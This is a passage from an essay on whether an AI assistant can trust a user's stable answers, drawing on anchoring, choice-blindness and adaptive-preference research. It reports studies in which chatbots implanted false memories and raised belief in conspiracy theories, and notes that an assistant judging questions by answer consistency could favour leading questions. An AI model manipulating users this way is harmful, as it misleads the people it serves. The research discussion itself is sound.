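| Continuing control | She has always wanted the lease, but can't leave it without paying £12,000 | She keeps revising a budget that nobody else has used |

To authorise something, a person has to know that they are authorising it. *Clinical and Ethical Implications of Impaired Executive Control Functions for Patient Autonomy* requires patients to understand that they are authorising treatment, as well as what the treatment involves. Mara could know every term of the lease and still think she was only discussing it. Before signing, the assistant should say, "If you say yes, I'll sign this today."

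Voluntariness is harder to judge. *Constructing Competence* points out that coercion can undermine a competent person's autonomy. *Normative Uncertainty and Normative Powers* asks whether an agreement is voluntary if someone accepts it only because of background injustice. If every other landlord in town refuses to rent to food charities, Mara may accept a bad lease freely in one sense but under pressure in another. An assistant's influence can also make her answers more consistent without making them more her own.

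Mara's right to decide comes from her position, so she can't gain it by giving the same answer each time she is asked. If the trustees have kept decisions about leases for themselves, her assistant needs their approval, however sure she is. They may also authorise her to decide alone, even though they know she often changes her mind.

How much a single answer has to settle depends partly on whether the person can change the decision later. Mara can correct a draft budget tomorrow, so today's answer needs to authorise only today's work. A signed lease is expensive to undo, so she has good reason to want to know before the assistant signs whether Monday's answer is likely to last. The stability tests are useful here as information for her to use in deciding. If her answers have conflicted, the assistant should tell her. If she understands that and still wants the lease, and the trustees have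 left the decision to her, the assistant should sign.

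## Stable answers that the questioning itself produced

Suppose Mara's answer passes every test. She says "reach more" on Monday and on Friday, to both wordings of the question, after seeing the preview and hearing the best objection. But on Monday her assistant had opened with "The waiting list has doubled this year. Would you like to reach more families?" If it had opened by mentioning the parcels that run out by the weekend, she might have said "fuller parcels" and stuck to that just as firmly.

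An instruction can have authority without being stable. Whether stability is enough to give an answer authority depends partly on what made the answer stable. Mara's answer may be stable because she already held a view before the conversation, or because the questioning produced one.

Questioning can make answers stable in several ways. People remember what they said and repeat it, and they find a view easier to retrieve once they have stated it. Martha Powell and Russell Fazio showed in 1984 that people who had expressed an attitude several times reported it faster afterwards. People may even act to fit an answer. In a 1980 experiment by Steven Sherman, some residents of an American town predicted whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting for a cancer charity, and almost half said they would. When the charity later asked, 31% of the people who had made a prediction agreed,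 compared with 4% of those who hadn't. Later studies of such questions have usually found much smaller effects. Still, because a question can change behaviour as well as answers, later behaviour may not be independent evidence of a genuine preference.

### Orderly prices from an arbitrary start

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard and a cordless trackball. The students said whether they would buy each one for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then named the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball.

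The researchers called this pattern coherent arbitrariness. An irrelevant number sets the general level of people's answers, and the answers are then consistent with one another at that level. Someone who has agreed to pay $25 for an average wine will also pay $25 for a better one. An observer who saw only the later answers would think they came from a settled view.

The effect persisted with experience in another experiment, in which 132 people listened to an unpleasant noise. Most then considered whether they would hear it again, one group for 10 cents and another for 50. Next, the participants said how much they would want to be paid to hear noises of different lengths, nine times in all. They asked for more money for longer noises, but the 50-cent group asked for an average of 60 cents and the 10-cent group for 40, and the gap didn't close over the nine rounds. This is a problem for Plott's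 view that practice and real incentives bring out people's underlying preferences.

Hearing what other people wanted did not help either. When small groups of students bid against each other to be paid for listening, the bids within each group converged, but on a price that depended on the group's starting number. The average payment was 59 cents in groups that started from a dollar and 8 cents in groups that started from 10 cents. If Mara's trustees have all read the same briefing from her assistant, she may learn little from their agreement with her.

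The starting number changed the price people put on the noise, but it didn't detectably change how annoying they found it compared with missing a bus or having a blood test. "Reach more" is closer to a comparison than to a price, so a starting number may affect it less. But the first question can sometimes determine whether people want something at all. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked some students whether they would pay $2 to hear Ariely read poetry, and others whether they would listen if he paid them $2. When the students then learned that the reading was free, 35% of the first group wanted to attend, compared with 8% of the second.

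### How strong the effect is, and how long it lasts

Other researchers have struggled to reproduce effects as large as those in the first experiment. Collins, in *Replicating anchoring effects*, quotes Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis, who ran the experiment with ordinary goods and found very weak effects. Maniadis and two other colleagues reported another failed replication, but Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, argued that its results were entirely consistent with the original.

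Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.27 between the starting number and people's valuations. When the number was openly random, the correlation was 0.21, so the number accounted for about 4% of the variation in valuations. Using real money made no clear difference. The correlations in the business students' experiment were higher, from 0.32 to 0.52.

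The part of an answer that the questioning produced can last. In *Uninformative Anchors Have Persistent Effects on Valuation Judgments*, Yoon and Fong (2019) had 150 students consider buying six items at a random price, then say what they would pay. For each extra dollar in the random price, students offered about 24 cents more that day. Eight weeks later, the effect was still 14 cents. Only 41 students correctly recalled the price, and they were no more affected than the others.

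Yoon and Fong then tested whether people were just standing by what they had said. In a second study with 628 people, half named their valuations on the first day, while the other half only said yes or no to the random prices and didn't name a valuation until a week later. The random prices influenced both groups about equally a week later, so considering the question seems to have been enough to produce the effect. Trying to stay consistent with their yes or no doesn't seem to explain the second group's result, since people whose valuations contradicted that answer were, if anything, more influenced.

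In their third study, an irrelevant question made people's answers more stable. People who had considered a fairly low random price changed their valuations less over the next week than people who had never considered one.

Gretchen Chapman and Eric Johnson suggested a mechanism that would explain this. A starting number brings to mind the features of an item that fit it, so a high price makes people think of what is good about the keyboard. People may keep those thoughts after forgetting the number. Similarly, Mara's first question might leave her with reasons for helping people on the waiting list already in mind.

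### Defending choices that people did not make

Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden gave people an answer more directly, in experiments on what they call choice blindness. They asked people to choose between two things, secretly swapped the chosen one for the other, and asked them to explain their choice. In the first study, in 2005, people picked the face they found more attractive from a pair. After the swap, they often failed to notice that they were looking at the other face, and explained why they preferred it. Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion* describes a version with jam and tea, in which shoppers pointed out the swap only a third of the time.

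In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested whether altering people's answers could change what they thought. Participants marked on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 policy proposals, such as returning Swedish schools to state control. The tablet then showed them four of their answers, two of which it had moved to the other side of the scale. Participants read each answer aloud and said what it meant, and half of them also explained their reasons. They could change any answer by pressing a button.

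They accepted about half of the altered answers, both in the first experiment, with 140 people, and in the second, with 232. They rated the proposals again a few minutes later and again after about a week:

| Share of answers on the opposite side from the original | Experiment 1, minutes later | Experiment 1, a week later | Experiment 2, minutes later | Experiment 2, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
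| Altered, and the participant accepted it | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
| Altered, and the participant corrected it | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Not altered | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |

Participants were more likely to correct an altered answer if they had been confident in the original one, as Mara would be if she had held her view for years. People who described themselves as more politically involved were no better at noticing the changes.

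Giving reasons seems to have deepened the change. When people accepted an altered answer, the pooled estimates imply that those who only read it aloud had moved about 10 points on a 100-point scale after a week, and those who also explained it had moved about 20. But people who had to explain their answers also corrected more of the altered ones, and the two groups didn't differ clearly when all the altered answers are counted. Asking for reasons may have helped some people notice the alteration while committing the rest to the altered answer. The extra corrections may also have removed the firmest views from the comparison of accepted answers, which would exaggerate the difference between the groups.

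Explaining an answer may influence people even when they don't think the answer is theirs. A project funded by the Portuguese foundation Fundação Bial compared choice blindness with a version that involved no deception, and found similar changes in attitude. Its researchers propose that believing an answer is one's own and explaining it can each change attitudes separately.

In Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *How to change the opinion on opinion change*, a summary of a research project, the choice-blindness researchers respond to a common objection, that the attitudes in these experiments were so shallow that people were answering more or less at random. They reply that the altered attitudes persisted. But persistence doesn't show that people held a firm view beforehand. Yoon and Fong's participants had no firm price for a humidifier, and the influence of a random number on their valuations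 also persisted. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which choosing changes people's preferences mostly when those preferences were already weak or uncertain. Most of the preferences an assistant has to ask about are weak or uncertain too.

An assistant could create the same effect by accident. If Mara says "reach more, if we can afford it" and the assistant replies "So growth is the priority. What makes that important to you?", she may not notice the change and give a reason for something she never said. The assistant should repeat her words exactly and let her correct them before it asks for reasons.

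### Conversations with AI that had lasting effects

Two studies from 2024 found that a short exchange with a chatbot could still affect people weeks later. Samantha Chan and colleagues showed 200 people a video of a robbery, then questioned most of them about it. Five of the 25 questions were misleading, such as one that mentioned the robbers' car when they had come on foot. A language-model chatbot that confirmed and elaborated on people's mistaken answers produced about 1.7 times as many false memories as a written questionnaire with the same questions. It misled people on 36% of the misleading questions. A week later, the people it had questioned had about as many false memories as before and were still more confident in them than people who had not been questioned.

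The other study, by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, used a chatbot to correct beliefs. More than 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, and the chatbot responded to their reasons over three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction had not faded two months later. A fact-checker who reviewed a sample of the chatbot's claims rated over 99% of them true.

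Both studies used models that are now outdated, but later work has made their results easier to interpret. In *Just the Facts* (2025), Costello and colleagues varied the chatbot's instructions and found that it no longer reduced belief when it had to argue without facts or evidence. This suggests people were responding to the reasons it gave. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. In the conversations they followed up, around two-fifths of the effect remained a month later. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

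A 2026 paper by Costello and others, *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies*, found that a chatbot could raise people's belief in a conspiracy theory about as much as lower it. So a lasting change after a conversation with AI doesn't show that the conversation was honest. Telling the chatbot to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote the theories but had less effect on its ability to refute them.

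### Accurate reasons and leading questions

Mara can't form a view about the bequest without being influenced by something. *The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) goes further, describing a person's preferences as arising from relationships with other people, institutions and technology. On that view, nobody has original preferences that an assistant could leave untouched, so it would make no sense to reject an answer just because a conversation helped to produce it.

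A more useful test is whether the thing that influenced her bears on the decision. If the waiting list really has doubled, that is a reason to reach more families, and there would be less reason to do so if it had shrunk. A social security number has the same effect whatever the keyboard is worth. Participants in Costello's first study could have checked the chatbot's claims and given up the new belief if the claims were false. Participants in Chan's study didn't know they had been told anything, because the false detail was embedded in a question about something else.

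"The waiting list has doubled. Would you like to reach more families?" is harder to judge. If the statement is false, any answer that depends on it is suspect, however often Mara repeats it. If it is true, it is relevant, but the assistant has put the best fact for one side next to the question and left out the best fact for the other. Her answer could then reflect good reasons and still depend on which of them she heard first.

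### Preferences that fit what was available

Circumstances can also make an answer stable without any questioning. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He called this an *adaptive preference*, a preference that a person unknowingly forms to fit the options they have. Such a preference can pass every stability test, because the circumstances behind it are there each time someone asks.

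Elster thought these preferences were a poor basis for judging how well off people are. Martha Nussbaum made a similar argument in *Women and Human Development* (2000), where she described Jayamma, an Indian labourer who had carried bricks for years for less pay than men received and didn't complain. If policymakers counted only what people say they want, they would have no reason to change her situation. Kanwal and Tran point to feminist and critical race scholars who refuse, for similar reasons, to take people's preferences about work, care and risk at face value when power is unequal.

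Critics object that discounting such preferences gives outsiders permission to ignore people who already have little power. Serene Khader argued in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) that people who put up with bad conditions often knowingly make a sensible trade. A woman may accept a restriction because she would lose her family's support if she defied it. Elizabeth Barnes has argued that people too readily use the idea of adaptive preferences to dismiss disabled people who say they are content with their lives. Everyone's wants adjust to what is possible, so being content with the available options doesn't prove that someone has been fooled.

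Both sides can accept that it is worth making another option available and asking again. Suppose Mara has said for ten years that she doesn't want a second site, but the charity could never have paid for one during that time. The bequest changes that, so her old answer may not cover the new situation. The assistant should tell her what the charity can now afford before relying on that answer. If she still doesn't want a second site, the assistant should not explain her answer away.

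### A check for path dependence

An answer is *path-dependent* if a different first question would have led the same person to a different but equally stable answer. Researchers can't observe both answers from the same person, but they can estimate how common path dependence is by randomly assigning people's first questions, then later asking everyone the same neutral question more than once.

The following figures are invented. Suppose 70% of charity managers who are first asked about the waiting list settle on "reach more", compared with 45% of those first asked about current families, and that 90% of each group repeat their answer a month later. Nine in ten managers would pass a test of stability over time in either group. But if the groups are otherwise alike, the first question decided the answer for at least 25 managers in every 100. More generally, if *p* and *q* are the shares who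 settle on one answer after each first question, the share whose answer is path-dependent is at least

|*p* − *q*|.

It could be much higher, because the question about the waiting list might push some people towards parcels, and these changes would partly cancel out.

The same figures imply that, of the 70 managers in 100 who said "reach more", between 25 and 55 would have said "fuller parcels" after the other question. If Mara were a typical member of the first group, the chance that she is one of them would be between 36% and 79%. If the waiting-list question never pushes anyone towards parcels, that chance is 36%.

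An experiment would need about 60 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 25 points, and nearly 400 to detect one of 10 points. A company with many users could reach those numbers for common kinds of question. It could do this without misleading anyone by varying which of two fair questions came first.

Strandberg and colleagues' data allow a rough version of the check, because the tablet chose at random which answers to alter. Of all the altered answers, including those participants corrected, about 26% were on the opposite side a week later in the first experiment, compared with 12% of the unaltered ones. In the second experiment, the figures were about 27% and 17%. So the false display determined which side people were on a week later for at least 10 to 14 of every 100 altered answers. These answers were less stable than the originals, however. Of the accepted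 answers that had switched sides within minutes, at least 44% in the first experiment and 30% in the second had switched back after a week. Asking again after a delay would have caught those but missed many of the others.

Ariely and colleagues' fifth experiment suggests that the check would fail if the assistant ran it on Mara alone by asking her the other first question now. Forty-four students heard three different noises. For each noise, they considered an offer and then named their own price. The offers were 10, 50 and 90 cents, in rising order for one group and falling order for the other. By the third noise, both groups had considered all three amounts, but those who had started at 10 cents asked for an average of 45 cents and those who had started at 90 asked for 63. The first question still had the most influence, even though the latest offers would have pushed them the other way.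 If Mara kept her answer after the second question, the assistant might wrongly conclude that the first hadn't mattered.

The assistant can't get round this by finding out how suggestible she is. *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, a 2024 analysis by Röseler, Weber and colleagues of more than 50,000 estimates, indicates that researchers don't have a dependable measure of how strongly starting numbers affect a given person.

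Mara can still base her decision on her answer even if it depends on how the questioning went. People choose careers after chance conversations, and those choices are still their own. But her assistant shouldn't count her consistency as independent support for the lease, because its first question may have produced that consistency.

### Which remedies have been tested

The simplest remedy is to start with a neutral question, such as "What would you like the bequest to do?" Experiments have tested this only indirectly, by including people who saw no starting number. In the first noise experiment, these people asked for an average of 44 cents, close to the 40 cents asked by the group that saw 10 cents, so a neutral question avoided the higher number's effect. But Yoon and Fong's results suggest that answers to neutral questions may be less stable than answers that follow a low random price.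 An assistant that judged its questions by how consistently people answered them could therefore favor leading questions.

It could also keep a record of everything it told Mara before she answered, in order. If a figure turned out to be wrong, she or a trustee could see which answers came after it. The record would help most with false statements, and much less with a fact that happened to come first. There seems to be no experiment on whether people who read such a record revise their answers.

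Confirmation through a separate channel, such as a form from the charity's treasurer, would show whether the assistant had misreported Mara's answer, but it probably wouldn't remove an influence she had already absorbed. Strandberg and colleagues altered people's answers on a tablet and collected later answers on paper, which still reflected the changes. In Yoon and Fong's pilot study, 55 students considered random prices in a laboratory and gave their last valuations online two to five months later. The prices still affected those valuations. The treasurer's form would be more useful if Mara filled it in before the assistant mentioned the bequest.

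There is better direct evidence for correcting a false claim. In the 2026 experiments on conspiracy theories, a further conversation that exposed the chatbot's false arguments reversed the beliefs the chatbot had created. If Mara's assistant discovers that the waiting list has not doubled, it should tell her so and say that it made the claim just before she first answered. It should then ask her again, without counting her earlier answers as confirmation.
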